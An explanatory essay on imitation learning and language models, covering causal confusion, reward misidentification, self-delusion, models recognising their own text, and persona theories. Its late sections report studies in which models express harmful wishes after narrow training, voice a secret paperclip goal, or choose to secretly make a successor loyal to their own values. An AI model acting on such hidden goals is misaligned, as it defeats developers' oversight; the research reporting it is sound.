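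To use trial runs, the learner needs a score for each episode, so someone must already have specified the goal. Imitation learning is supposed to work without such a score. The method also relies on each variable describing one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the MountainCar variables together, the score after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, argue that this separation is unnecessary. They apply the same remedy to a simulated two-armed robot that passes a cube from one gripper to the other. Six other cubes lay nearby during training, and removing them made an ordinary cloned policy much worse. The policy with a tested causal graph did substantially better, and about as well as one trained on randomly varied scenes, without extra demonstrations.

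### When does the learner need the expert again?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues dispute the diagnosis in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021). They point out that the policies in de Haan and colleagues' experiments could see all the relevant variables, so there was no hidden confounder. With unlimited data covering every combination, and a network flexible enough to represent the expert's rule, cloning would learn that rule. In the invented recording above, the driver brakes on four frames while the light is off, which shows that the light isn't the reason for braking. A network with too little data or capacity can get those frames wrong with almost no increase in its training error.

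On this view, the imitator fails because of covariate shift, a difference between the situations in training and those the policy meets later. The policy's own actions make this worse by affecting what it sees next. Spencer and colleagues report that cloning gave reasonable results when they repeated such experiments with better optimisation and other kinds of network. On the standard tasks, a clone trained on 25 demonstrations scored −107.8 on MountainCar against the expert's −99.6, and 3,258 on Hopper against 3,554. They accept, however, that a truly hidden common cause would make cloning fail even with unlimited data.

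They describe three regimes, which need different amounts of interaction:

| Regime | Conditions | What the learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The policy can represent the expert's rule | Enough demonstrations |
| "Goldilocks" | It can't, but the expert sometimes visits every situation the policy will reach | Demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | It can't, and the policy reaches situations the expert never visited | Repeated access to the expert |

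In the Goldilocks regime, if the policy reaches no situation more than C times as often as the expert did, plain cloning does worse than the expert by at most TCuε. With C = 10, u = 1 and the same error of 0.01 over 100 steps, that bound is 10, between the linear figure of 1 and the quadratic figure of 100. A simulator can remove the factor C. The learner practises in it without further input from the expert, compares how often it and the expert reach each situation, and reweights the demonstrations to match. If it spends 10% of its time near the edge of the road and the expert spent 1%, each demonstration from there counts ten times as much. Training on the reweighted demonstrations produces a new policy that reaches different situations, so the learner repeats the procedure.

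Spencer and colleagues speculate that the Goldilocks regime is common in practice. They could not show this on the usual benchmarks, because plain cloning already did well on them.

People disagree over whether to call this problem causal confusion or covariate shift, but *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes it as a standing hazard of imitation learning under either name. Driving policies that see the car's speed learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Some general-purpose robot policies tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. These robot policies lose the goal itself, because the instruction distinguishes one task from another in the same scene.

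The paper notes that, unless developers could query the expert as in DAgger, each case has so far needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of the fixes transfer. To address the harm done by long histories, *BPP* (2026) uses a vision-language model to pick out the few past frames that matter. *GABRIL* (2025) steers the policy's attention using records of where a human looked. The robot in *CUPID* (2025) had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book was stacked on top. It had come to associate the horizontal pull with a white background, and often pulled that way even when there was a book on top, causing that book to fall. Its success rate rose from 44% to 84% after the researchers identified the demonstrations behind the failures and rebalanced the training data.

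### The same fault in learned rewards

Inferring a reward instead of copying actions does not remove the hazard. In principle, comparisons between runs can identify a reward closely, but that result assumes unlimited data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. The comparisons covered every pair among only 324 runs, which came from an expert policy with varying amounts of random action. The preferences followed a known true reward. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

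| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the runs brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The reward model should have learned to reward a smaller distance between the spoon and the mouth, but it learned to reward a smaller signed difference between their positions. That difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head. This policy scored 277 under the learned reward, while the successful policy scored 124. The robot pursued the learned goal competently, but that goal was not the person's, and the error appeared only when the robot reached positions that the comparisons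 had not covered.

Irrelevant inputs, noisy preferences and missing information all made the problem worse. When the reward model's inputs did not show what happened to the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents, and succeeded in only 4% of attempts. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited inputs succeeded in 99%. Validation accuracy was a poor guide to these failures, as one reward model with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%.

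More comparisons did correct the reward in a simulated running task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on speed. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the fault reward confusion and treats it as causal confusion that arises during reward learning. Someone comparing the robot's new runs would notice a spoon behind the head at once, much as the expert in DAgger sees the learner's mistakes. For this reason, Tien and colleagues suggest collecting preferences in rounds, but they explored this only in a preliminary way.

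### Can demonstrations alone reveal the causes?

De Haan and colleagues tried and failed to find the causes of the expert's actions from recordings. If a variable influences the expert, it should help predict her action even when the previous state and action are known. On MountainCar, the two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the irrelevant variable shared 0.654. Given the previous state and action, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so the test found no causes. The simulator calculates the car's new position and speed exactly from the previous state and action, so once those are known, the new values add no information about the expert's action. This violates faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it.

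Newer methods replace faithfulness with assumptions about noise. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) recover a policy from a fixed set of demonstrations even when a hidden factor affects both the states and the actions. Suppose a gust keeps pushing a drone to the right. The pilot corrects by half a degree for every metre off course, but the recording contains the drone's actual turn, which combines the correction with the push. When the drone is two metres off course, the pilot corrects by 1 degree to the left, but the gust cancels 0.6 degrees of that, so a clone learns to turn by only 0.4 degrees.

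Now group the recorded moments by where the drone was a minute earlier, before the present gust began. The old position helps predict the present position but carries no information about the present gust. In a group that is on average two metres off course, the pushes of many different gusts cancel out, and the average turn is the pilot's full 1 degree. Statisticians call the old position an instrumental variable. Shao and colleagues look for a policy π that satisfies

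E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

where a_t is the recorded action, h_t is the history up to now, and h_{t−k} is the history up to k steps ago. In words, whatever the policy leaves unexplained should average zero for every older history.

The method works only if the noise adds to the expert's action and dies out within k steps, and if k or an upper limit on it is known. The longer the noise lasts, the older the history the method has to use, and the less useful that history is for predicting the present. If the pilot also knows something that the recording omits, such as a weather forecast, the method recovers only the best estimate of her action based on the history. Shao and colleagues note that identifying the expert's policy is generally impossible without assumptions of this kind.

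*Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to know how long the noise lasts. Its method tests progressively older states as instruments and accepts the first one that is statistically independent of what the fitted policy leaves unexplained. With unlimited data, this finds a valid instrument in linear systems as long as some of the noise is not Gaussian (does not follow a bell curve). If all the noise is Gaussian, every candidate passes, valid or not. Nonlinear systems need a different technical condition. In three simulated environments, the method chose valid instruments and improved the learned policies.

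*CausalWAM* (2026) studies when observations and actions are enough to separate the hidden variables that drive an action from irrelevant ones. A model that perfectly reproduces the observations and actions may still not have identified the full hidden state. In the all-Gaussian case, we can't tell from the recording which instrument to trust, but we could see the pilot's correction directly by asking her to fly the same course in still air.

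## What changes when a predictor's own outputs become its inputs?

The imitators that failed at driving and feeding had learned the wrong cue or reached situations missing from their data. Even a model that predicts an expert perfectly can go wrong when it acts, if the expert knew something that the recordings leave out. While the model only watches, each of the expert's actions is evidence of what the expert knew. Once the model chooses the actions itself, they no longer provide that evidence, but the model may still treat them as if they did. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion. It differs from causal confusion, which is a mistake about the expert's reasons.

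### The prize and the frog

Suppose one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the box with the prize. A model trains on many recordings that show which box she opened and what was inside, but not what she knew.

Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, and a the number of the box that someone opens. The expert's choice follows θ exactly, so P(a = 1 | θ = 1) = 1 and P(a = 1 | θ = 2) = 0. The model can't see θ, so its prediction of her choice averages over the two arrangements:

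P(a = 1) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

If the expert now opens box 1 while the model watches, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The model therefore predicts a prize with probability 1, and it is right every time.

Now the model takes the expert's place. It gives each box a probability of ½, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it applies the same formula to its own choice, it again predicts a prize in box 1 with probability 1, even though the box it picks contains a frog half the time. It would have made the same prediction about box 2 if it had opened that one.

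The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention. The model chose without knowing θ, so it was equally likely to open box 1 under either arrangement. Both conditional probabilities are therefore ½, instead of 1 and 0:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The problem also arises with an imperfect expert. If she opened the right box 80% of the time, the model would predict a prize with probability 0.8 after its own random choice, although the correct probability would still be ½. More recordings would not help, because the model already predicts the expert correctly.

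### When the hidden variable is an intention

θ can stand for anything the expert knew that the record omits, including what she was trying to do. Suppose a cook reaches for a sieve when she wants clear soup and for flour when she wants thick soup. A robot that watches her can infer her goal from what she picks up. If the robot cooks for her without knowing which soup she wants, it may pick up the sieve at random, then infer from the sieve in its own hand that she wants clear soup. In this case, self-delusion is an error in attributing a goal.

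This inference is a mistake if the prize's location was settled before the model chose a box. Ortega and colleagues note that if the choice determined the location, P(θ | do(a)) would equal P(θ | a), and the model's certainty would be correct. Similarly, a model making up a story can write that a character picked up a sieve and then write that she wants clear soup, because nothing had settled her goal before. It makes sense for a model to treat its earlier words as binding when they determine a goal, but not as evidence about a fact or about someone else's goal.

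The text a chatbot continues contains its own words as well as the user's, but only the user's words are evidence of what the user knows and wants. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the name is in the text, the model may take it as evidence that Maxwell was the author, since people who name an author usually know who it was.

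### Learning only from the results

The learner can avoid this problem by treating its own past actions as interventions, so that its beliefs change only in response to what happened next. This amounts to Thompson sampling, an established method for acting under uncertainty. The learner samples a value of θ from its current beliefs, does what the expert would do if that value were true, and then updates its beliefs on the result.

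Ortega and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a gambling machine that has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model starts by pulling arm 3 and wins nothing. Its initial belief that arm 3 is best was 0.2. If it counts its own pull as evidence, the new belief is

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.33

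If it counts only the result, the new belief is

0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 0.08

The deluded model has become more confident in an arm that just failed. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each model. The deluded model, which counted its own pulls as evidence, settled on a wrong arm in two of its three runs. The other model explored more and came to favour the best arm in all three.

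A network can learn to do this from two training signals, which Ortega and colleagues call factual and counterfactual teaching. The learner acts for itself while an expert who knows θ watches. Factual teaching scores the learner's prediction of each result against the actual result. A learner that opens boxes at random finds a frog half the time, so it learns to predict a prize with probability ½. Counterfactual teaching scores the learner's prediction of the expert's action, using the logarithmic loss on the action the expert says she would have taken, whatever the learner did. The learner then continues from its own action, not hers.

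DAgger collects the same kind of answers from an expert, but its advantage over behavioral cloning shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. When θ is hidden, the bias remains no matter how good those predictions are.

Some learners don't need this remedy. If the learner can see θ, its own action adds nothing to what it knows about θ, so conditioning and intervening give the same answer. Informative observations can make the two answers nearly equal. If a label on one box identifies the prize correctly 99% of the time, a learner that opens the labelled box should expect a prize with probability 0.99, and self-delusion only raises this to 1. Ortega and colleagues therefore expect the effect of self-delusion to be negligible in many practical settings. The risk is greater when the observations are ambiguous and the learner can't collect more.

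Recordings alone cannot supply the counterfactual signal. If the expert in a recording opened box 2 and the learner opens box 1, the recording doesn't show what would happen next. A recording in which the expert opened box 1 doesn't help either, because she opened box 1 only when the prize was there. Ortega and colleagues called this an open problem in 2021. Zeng and colleagues have since dealt with hidden confounders in fixed demonstrations, but only under assumptions about the noise.

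Douglas and colleagues show that the learner does not need the expert if it trains on the results of its own actions. They trained a small model on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of ten switches were the same in every game, while those of the last five varied and were known only to the experts. From these records, a model learns that the lock opens once a player has set the last five switches. The researchers then had the model play, labelled its unsuccessful games as failures and trained it on them. A measure of the gap between its predicted and true chances of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate at finding the code barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, so retraining mainly corrected its predictions.

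In another of their examples, retraining makes a model better at pursuing a goal. A player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. A model trains on players who choose at random, and then plays as the winners among them did. Only a third of those winners started with a diamond, because most players who did so picked a heart later and lost. The model therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would always follow one with two more. If it trains repeatedly on its own winning games, the probability that it starts with a diamond rises to ½, then ⅔, then ⅘, and approaches 1.

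### How a model's earlier answers affect its later ones

Experiments with language models have found effects that resemble self-delusion. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked a model which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked for a final answer. The second prompt either showed or masked the model's first answer. Showing the answer added no new information, but it raised the model's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all versions of the test, including some that added advice from another model, the model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. The effect disappeared when the prompt said the first answer came from another model.

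Earlier mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and replaced some of their earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made, and this happened with larger models too. This may be because θ includes the writer's competence. In ordinary text, a page full of mistakes is evidence of a careless writer, who will probably make more.

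Models that reason before answering did not show this effect in Sinha and colleagues' task. But Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that failed attempts in the context lowered the performance of 11 models on reasoning tasks by 10–20%. Even models that successfully checked the attempts did not fully avoid this drop.

A model's earlier answers still affect its later ones after post-training, but in a different way. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Marcus Armstrong (2026) inserted a "yes" or "no" answer to one question into a model's side of a conversation, then asked a related question. The inserted answer shifted the next one in all 22 open models tested. He also strengthened the model's internal trace of having said "yes". This pushed the next answer towards "no" for 0–21% of questions in three pretrained models, and for 14–49% in the versions trained to follow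 instructions.

### Can a model tell its own text from other text?

To treat its own words as interventions, a model first has to distinguish them from everyone else's. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of this in the entropy of the model's predictions:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over every possible next token, and p is the probability of each. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and log 2, or 0.69 nats, when its probability is split evenly between two tokens. Across several families of post-trained models, entropy was three to four times lower on the model's own text than on other text. For one 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 on web pages.

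This comparison overstates the effect of authorship, because a chat answer differs from a web page in many other ways. G. and Lindsey therefore also had five models answer the same 20 questions in the same format, and compared those answers. Each model still had its lowest entropy on its own answers, but the difference was much smaller. It was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size, reaching 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

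The pretrained version of Llama showed no such gap. But the "own" answers in that test came from the post-trained version, so the pretrained model was not reading its own output. Olmo 3 allows a better test because its developers released checkpoints from the end of each stage of training. G. and Lindsey had each checkpoint read its own output and that of other models.

| Checkpoint | Entropy on its own text, in the assistant's turn | Entropy on its own text, in the user's turn or without chat format |
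|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower | Higher |
| After direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, with a slightly wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap |

In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning and DPO were enough to produce the effect, although both used off-policy data. This counts against the view that a model can only learn to distinguish its own outputs through on-policy training. Ackerman and Panickssery provide some support for that view. They found that a small Llama chat model could reliably tell its own writing from people's, while the pretrained version could not, and they attributed this to the chat model's experience with its own outputs during post-training. The Olmo 3 results come from a single series of checkpoints, but one clear case is enough to show that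 on-policy training isn't necessary. It may still help, since the reinforcement learning stage widened the gap. G. and Lindsey also leave open whether on-policy training could produce a different kind of recognition.

A model's confidence when predicting its own text may build on itself. Post-training usually trains only the assistant's turns, which may make the model more confident there. Confident predictions produce text with few surprises, which makes the next prediction more confident. In tests, an unexpected token raised entropy and an expected one lowered it, even in the pretrained model. Strengthening the model's internal representation of surprise also raised entropy. Some of the gap in entropy between a model's own text and other text may therefore arise because its own text is more predictable to it, even if the model does not separately judge who wrote it.

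### Does lower entropy show that a model has intentions?

Low entropy doesn't show that a model treats its words as interventions. In the prize-or-frog problem, the deluded model's prediction has an entropy of 0, while the correct prediction's entropy is 0.69. A model that is confident after reading its own words may be deluded, or it may have already settled on its output.

G. and Lindsey found some evidence that models settle on a topic in advance. They gave models open prompts such as "Think of a food" 50 times each. The post-trained model kept choosing the same few topics, while the pretrained model's choices varied more. The researchers then used prefills, where they wrote the start of the model's answer for it. A prefill about haggis fits a request to describe haggis, but after an open prompt it probably departs from the food the model would have chosen. In all eight subjects they tried,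 the post-trained model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher when the prefill followed the open prompt than when it followed the specific request. The pretrained model showed the opposite pattern.

We would expect this if the post-trained model had picked a topic before it started writing. But haggis is also an unlikely start to an answer about food in general, and unlikely tokens raise entropy anyway.

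In a further test, the researchers asked the model whether someone had prefilled its answer. After the model had answered an open prompt, they replaced its stored internal representation of that prompt with the one for the specific request. The model then wrongly reported a prefill for all eight subjects. When there was a prefill about haggis, the same replacement made the model stop reporting it. The model's report therefore depends on comparing its answer with something it stored while reading the prompt. G. and Lindsey interpret that stored information as an intended topic, but it could also be the request itself, since an answer about pizza doesn't fit a request to describe haggis. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models check text against their earlier internal states to tell intended from unintended outputs.

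Choosing a topic in advance is at most a modest form of pursuing a goal. It would be a stronger sign if the model returned to its own choice after someone had moved it away, but entropy doesn't measure this. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that some recent models often return to their usual preference after an inserted answer contradicts it, even when they don't identify the answer as inserted.

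Low entropy is also a poor predictor of whether a model will claim to have written a text. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), G. reports that Llama had low entropy on famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence but correctly denied writing them. Llama also claimed to have written summaries that came from a pretrained model. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to pick the author of a text from a list of all ten. The models were right 10–11% of the time, about the same as guessing, and only four or five ever named themselves.

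G. and Lindsey used simple prompts and models well behind the best available. Many models now work as agents, constantly switching between their own words and material such as web pages and program output. Nobody knows yet whether the entropy gap persists under those conditions.

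## What can a model learn about goals from text alone?

During pretraining, a language model gets a vast record of what people wanted and what they did about it, but it never acts and sees what happens. Whether it can learn a goal this way depends on what "learning a goal" means. It could mean knowing of the goal, acting on it when prompted, or pursuing it by default. For example, someone who has only read cookbooks might know that consommé should be clear. She might also be able to make it clear when a customer orders it, and find another method if the first fails. Or she might strain every soup she makes without being asked.

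### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, doubts that text can give a model any goal. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he used John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next token, Sutton replied that this is not a goal, because the model's predictions have no effect on the tokens it receives.

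Sutton argues that without a goal, there is no right thing to say. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that gets reward, so an agent can check its beliefs about what to do. Text only shows what somebody did in some situation and implies that the reader should do the same. Sutton therefore denies that pretraining gives a model prior knowledge, because a prior is a first guess about what is true, and experience can later correct that guess. He also distinguishes predicting what a person would say from predicting what will happen, and says that a model doesn't adjust when a user's reply is unexpected.

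Patel answered that models do adjust within a conversation, for example when they abandon a failing approach to a maths problem. He also argued that imitation gives a model a reasonable starting point, because it gets some answers right and reinforcement learning can build on those. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he regards mathematics as closer to planning than to learning how the physical world behaves. He opposes starting from text mainly because, in his view, methods built on human knowledge have always lost to methods that learn from experience, and people who start with human knowledge get locked into that approach.

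Sutton is right about the pretraining objective, because the model's predictions don't change the passage. But training without a goal could still produce a policy that pursues one when used. The people who wrote the text had goals, and a model that imitates them well may also imitate how they pursued those goals.

### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, question whether text can teach a model even what its writers meant. They distinguish form, such as the marks on a page, from communicative intent, which is what someone uses the marks to convey and which concerns something outside language. They define meaning as a relation between the two:

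M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents those expressions can evoke. A model trained only on text gets the expressions without the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn meaning.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the speakers. It manages small talk, and when the other speaker describes a new coconut catapult, it can send back the sort of praise that followed earlier inventions. Later she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't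 know what sticks or bears are.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the octopus argument as being about causal structure in the world that language reflects only indirectly. The octopus heard only one pair of people chatting, while the web contains many accounts of bears, weapons and people's failed attempts to use weapons on bears. A chatbot's good advice about bears would therefore not refute the argument, since it could come from similar advice in the training data. The more basic question is whether words contain enough evidence for a reader to infer intents.

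### Why prediction rewards inferring goals

Jacob Andreas argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that language models can learn to infer writers' beliefs and aims from text. Those beliefs and aims influence writers' words, so a model that infers them can predict the words better. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an example from a pretrained Claude model. The model was given the start of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been pursuing the same job for months. It continued the story with David giving a lukewarm reference. To do this reliably, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

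Suppose half the recipes in a collection are for clear soup and half are for thick soup. Writers mention a sieve in 90% of the clear recipes and 10% of the thick ones. The word "skim" comes later in 80% of the clear recipes and 10% of the thick ones, whether or not the recipe mentions a sieve. If g is the writer's goal, the best prediction is

P(skim | text) = Σ P(skim | g) × P(g | text)

where the sum runs over the two goals. After reading "sieve", a model that infers the goal gives clear soup a probability of 0.9, and so gives "skim" a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A model that ignores the clue gives it 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. Under the logarithmic loss, the average penalty in recipes that mention a sieve is 0.58 for the first model and 0.74 for the second. Training therefore favours the model that infers the goal, although it never receives a label for any goal.

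A model could make the same prediction by learning that "skim" often follows "sieve", without representing a goal. But a writer's goal affects hundreds of later words, and one estimate of the goal can replace hundreds of such associations. This is a reason to expect models to attribute goals. It also answers part of Bender and Koller's argument, because a reader can infer an intent that the text never states. As with inferring rewards from behaviour, though, several goals can fit the same evidence. Andreas's argument also concerns only the writers' goals, and a model can infer a goal without having that goal itself.

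### One author, many characters

Janus (2022) and Shanahan et al. (2023) describe a pretrained model as a simulator. In G. and Lindsey's summary of this view, the model can play any character implicit in its training data but has no particular identity of its own. Marks et al. develop the view into the persona selection model, in which pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They compare the language model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. They are willing to attribute goals to the Assistant but are more cautious about attributing them to the language model.

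This account explains why narrow training can have broad effects. A model trained to write insecure code may start expressing a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues suggest that writing insecure code unasked is evidence of a malicious character, so the training makes the Assistant more malicious. If the prompts in the training examples ask for insecure code, the broad effect disappears. A model can also learn a behavior from descriptions alone, without demonstrations. In an experiment they cite, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of a statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it replied in German.

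In another example from Marks and colleagues, researchers wrote the start of a Claude model's reasoning, including a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model then wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues think post-training is very unlikely to have encouraged this, whereas paperclips are a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. The model had learned of the goal from text and could play a character who had it. The example is no evidence that the model would make paperclips if nobody had brought up a secret goal.

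Measurements of models' internal activity support the claim that characters come from pretraining. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded this activity in three models while each played up to 275 roles. It differed most between fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, and characters resembling the Assistant, such as consultants and reviewers. The main differences were nearly identical when the pretrained version of one model read the answers given in those roles. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that patterns of activity associated with character traits form early in pretraining, and that adding them to the post-trained model still changes its behaviour.

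Post-training has a large effect on which character a model plays by default. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) measured how likely a small model was to complete "As an AI language model, I don't have" with a word such as "feelings". The pretrained model could play a chatbot that denied having feelings if a story called for one, but otherwise gave these completions a probability near zero. Supervised fine-tuning on 0.65 billion tokens, after pretraining on 4 trillion, made them about 200 times more likely. The new default may not be stable, since Lu and colleagues found that models drift away from the Assistant character when users are emotionally vulnerable or press them to reflect on their own workings.

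It is hard to say what would refute the persona account. Models make some mistakes that are very unlike human ones, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the limited abilities of the model simulating the character, not to the character itself, which leaves fewer observations that could count against their view. They also leave open whether a model could have goals that don't belong to any character. G. and Lindsey suggest that post-training may eventually turn simulating a character into something closer to acting as one, and take models' recognition of their own outputs as one sign of this.

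### From reading about experiments to doing them

Lampinen and colleagues directly tested whether a learner can pursue a goal after training only on records. They trained an agent to experiment on five connected variables by imitating an expert, without any reward, so its training was much like that of the language models that Sutton criticises.

Lampinen and colleagues explain why this could work in principle. A learner can copy the expert's routine of experiments without understanding the system it is working on. If it then runs the routine on a new system, the results contain the information it needs to reach the goal. The records therefore don't have to describe every system the learner will encounter, as long as they show how to use such results.

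The agent succeeded on systems that depended on a link missing from all its records. Simpler rules, such as repeating whichever setting produced the highest value of the target variable or changing the variable most correlated with it, can also have some success in these tests. But the agent's choices matched the optimal ones more closely than they matched those of any of four such rules.

The agent needed varied training records. Its training covered 1,277 possible patterns of influence. When Lampinen and colleagues cut the number to 428, it did less well on new patterns, and with 195 it did poorly. It also had to be able to act during the test to do well, although watching the variables change on their own helped somewhat.

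Another version had ten variables and a cue that showed which five mattered. The agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even in combinations missing from its training.

This is evidence against the strongest form of Sutton's claim, because training without reward produced an agent that took effective steps towards a goal in systems it had never seen. But a cue always indicated which variable to raise, so the agent was acting on a goal when prompted. Sutton's point about right and wrong also applies, since the agent copied a competent expert and nothing in its training would have revealed an incompetent one.

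### What explanations add

Unlike a bare record of actions, text often includes reasons. Lampinen and colleagues studied this with a game in which objects vary in colour, shape and texture. In each round, the player earns a reward by picking the object that is unique in one of these features, but isn't told which feature counts. During three practice trials, the player can use a magic wand to change an object and test one feature at a time. In the last trial, the wand is gone and each object is unique in a different feature.

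The agents again learned by imitating an expert, but they also learned to predict short explanations, such as "shape was the feature that mattered". They learned the game much less well without these explanations.

In a related task, the researchers always made the rewarded object unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the expert's behaviour in the training records fitted three goals equally well. In later tests, a different object was unique in each feature. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. The explanations determined which goal the agents pursued, and wrong explanations would presumably have done so just as effectively.

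Lampinen and colleagues also turned the game into text for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no post-training. The prompt contained four complete games in which only two of the three features ever mattered, then a new game in which the third feature mattered. Chinchilla could solve the new game when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and did so most reliably with both. Without them, it had some success with the two familiar features but failed to generalise to the third.

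The result depended on a carefully prepared prompt. The researchers chose the best of ten candidate prompts for each test, using practice games with the familiar features. Chinchilla also did worse if the expert in the examples stopped experimenting after finding the answer. The drop was largest when texture was the new feature, because the expert tried texture last, so those examples never showed it being tested. Chinchilla had learned enough from pretraining to carry out a strategy for a stated goal, but a person had to supply the goal and examples of the strategy.

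### Does writing about AI change how a model acts?

Researchers have tested whether text can also influence what a model does by default by changing the training text and measuring the model's later choices. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents, which included news articles, research papers and science fiction, showed AI systems behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

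The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions each. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The table shows how often each model, before any post-training, chose the misaligned action, the one that goes against what its developers intend.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios that the documents covered | Scenarios that they did not cover |
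|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so 45% and 51% don't show a strong preference for either action. The documents about well-behaved AI had a much clearer effect, which extended to scenarios they did not cover and persisted after the models went through the same post-training. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model that had read these documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary text. The model that had read about badly behaved AI also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one, although adding such documents at other stages of training caused lasting harm.

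These results fit the persona account's prediction that descriptions of AI will affect how a model plays an AI. The differences between the models persisted after post-training, even without a prompt describing the assistant. But each test was a single choice between two written options. Tice and colleagues call what they measured a propensity, and their models were too weak to carry out the actions. They also trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

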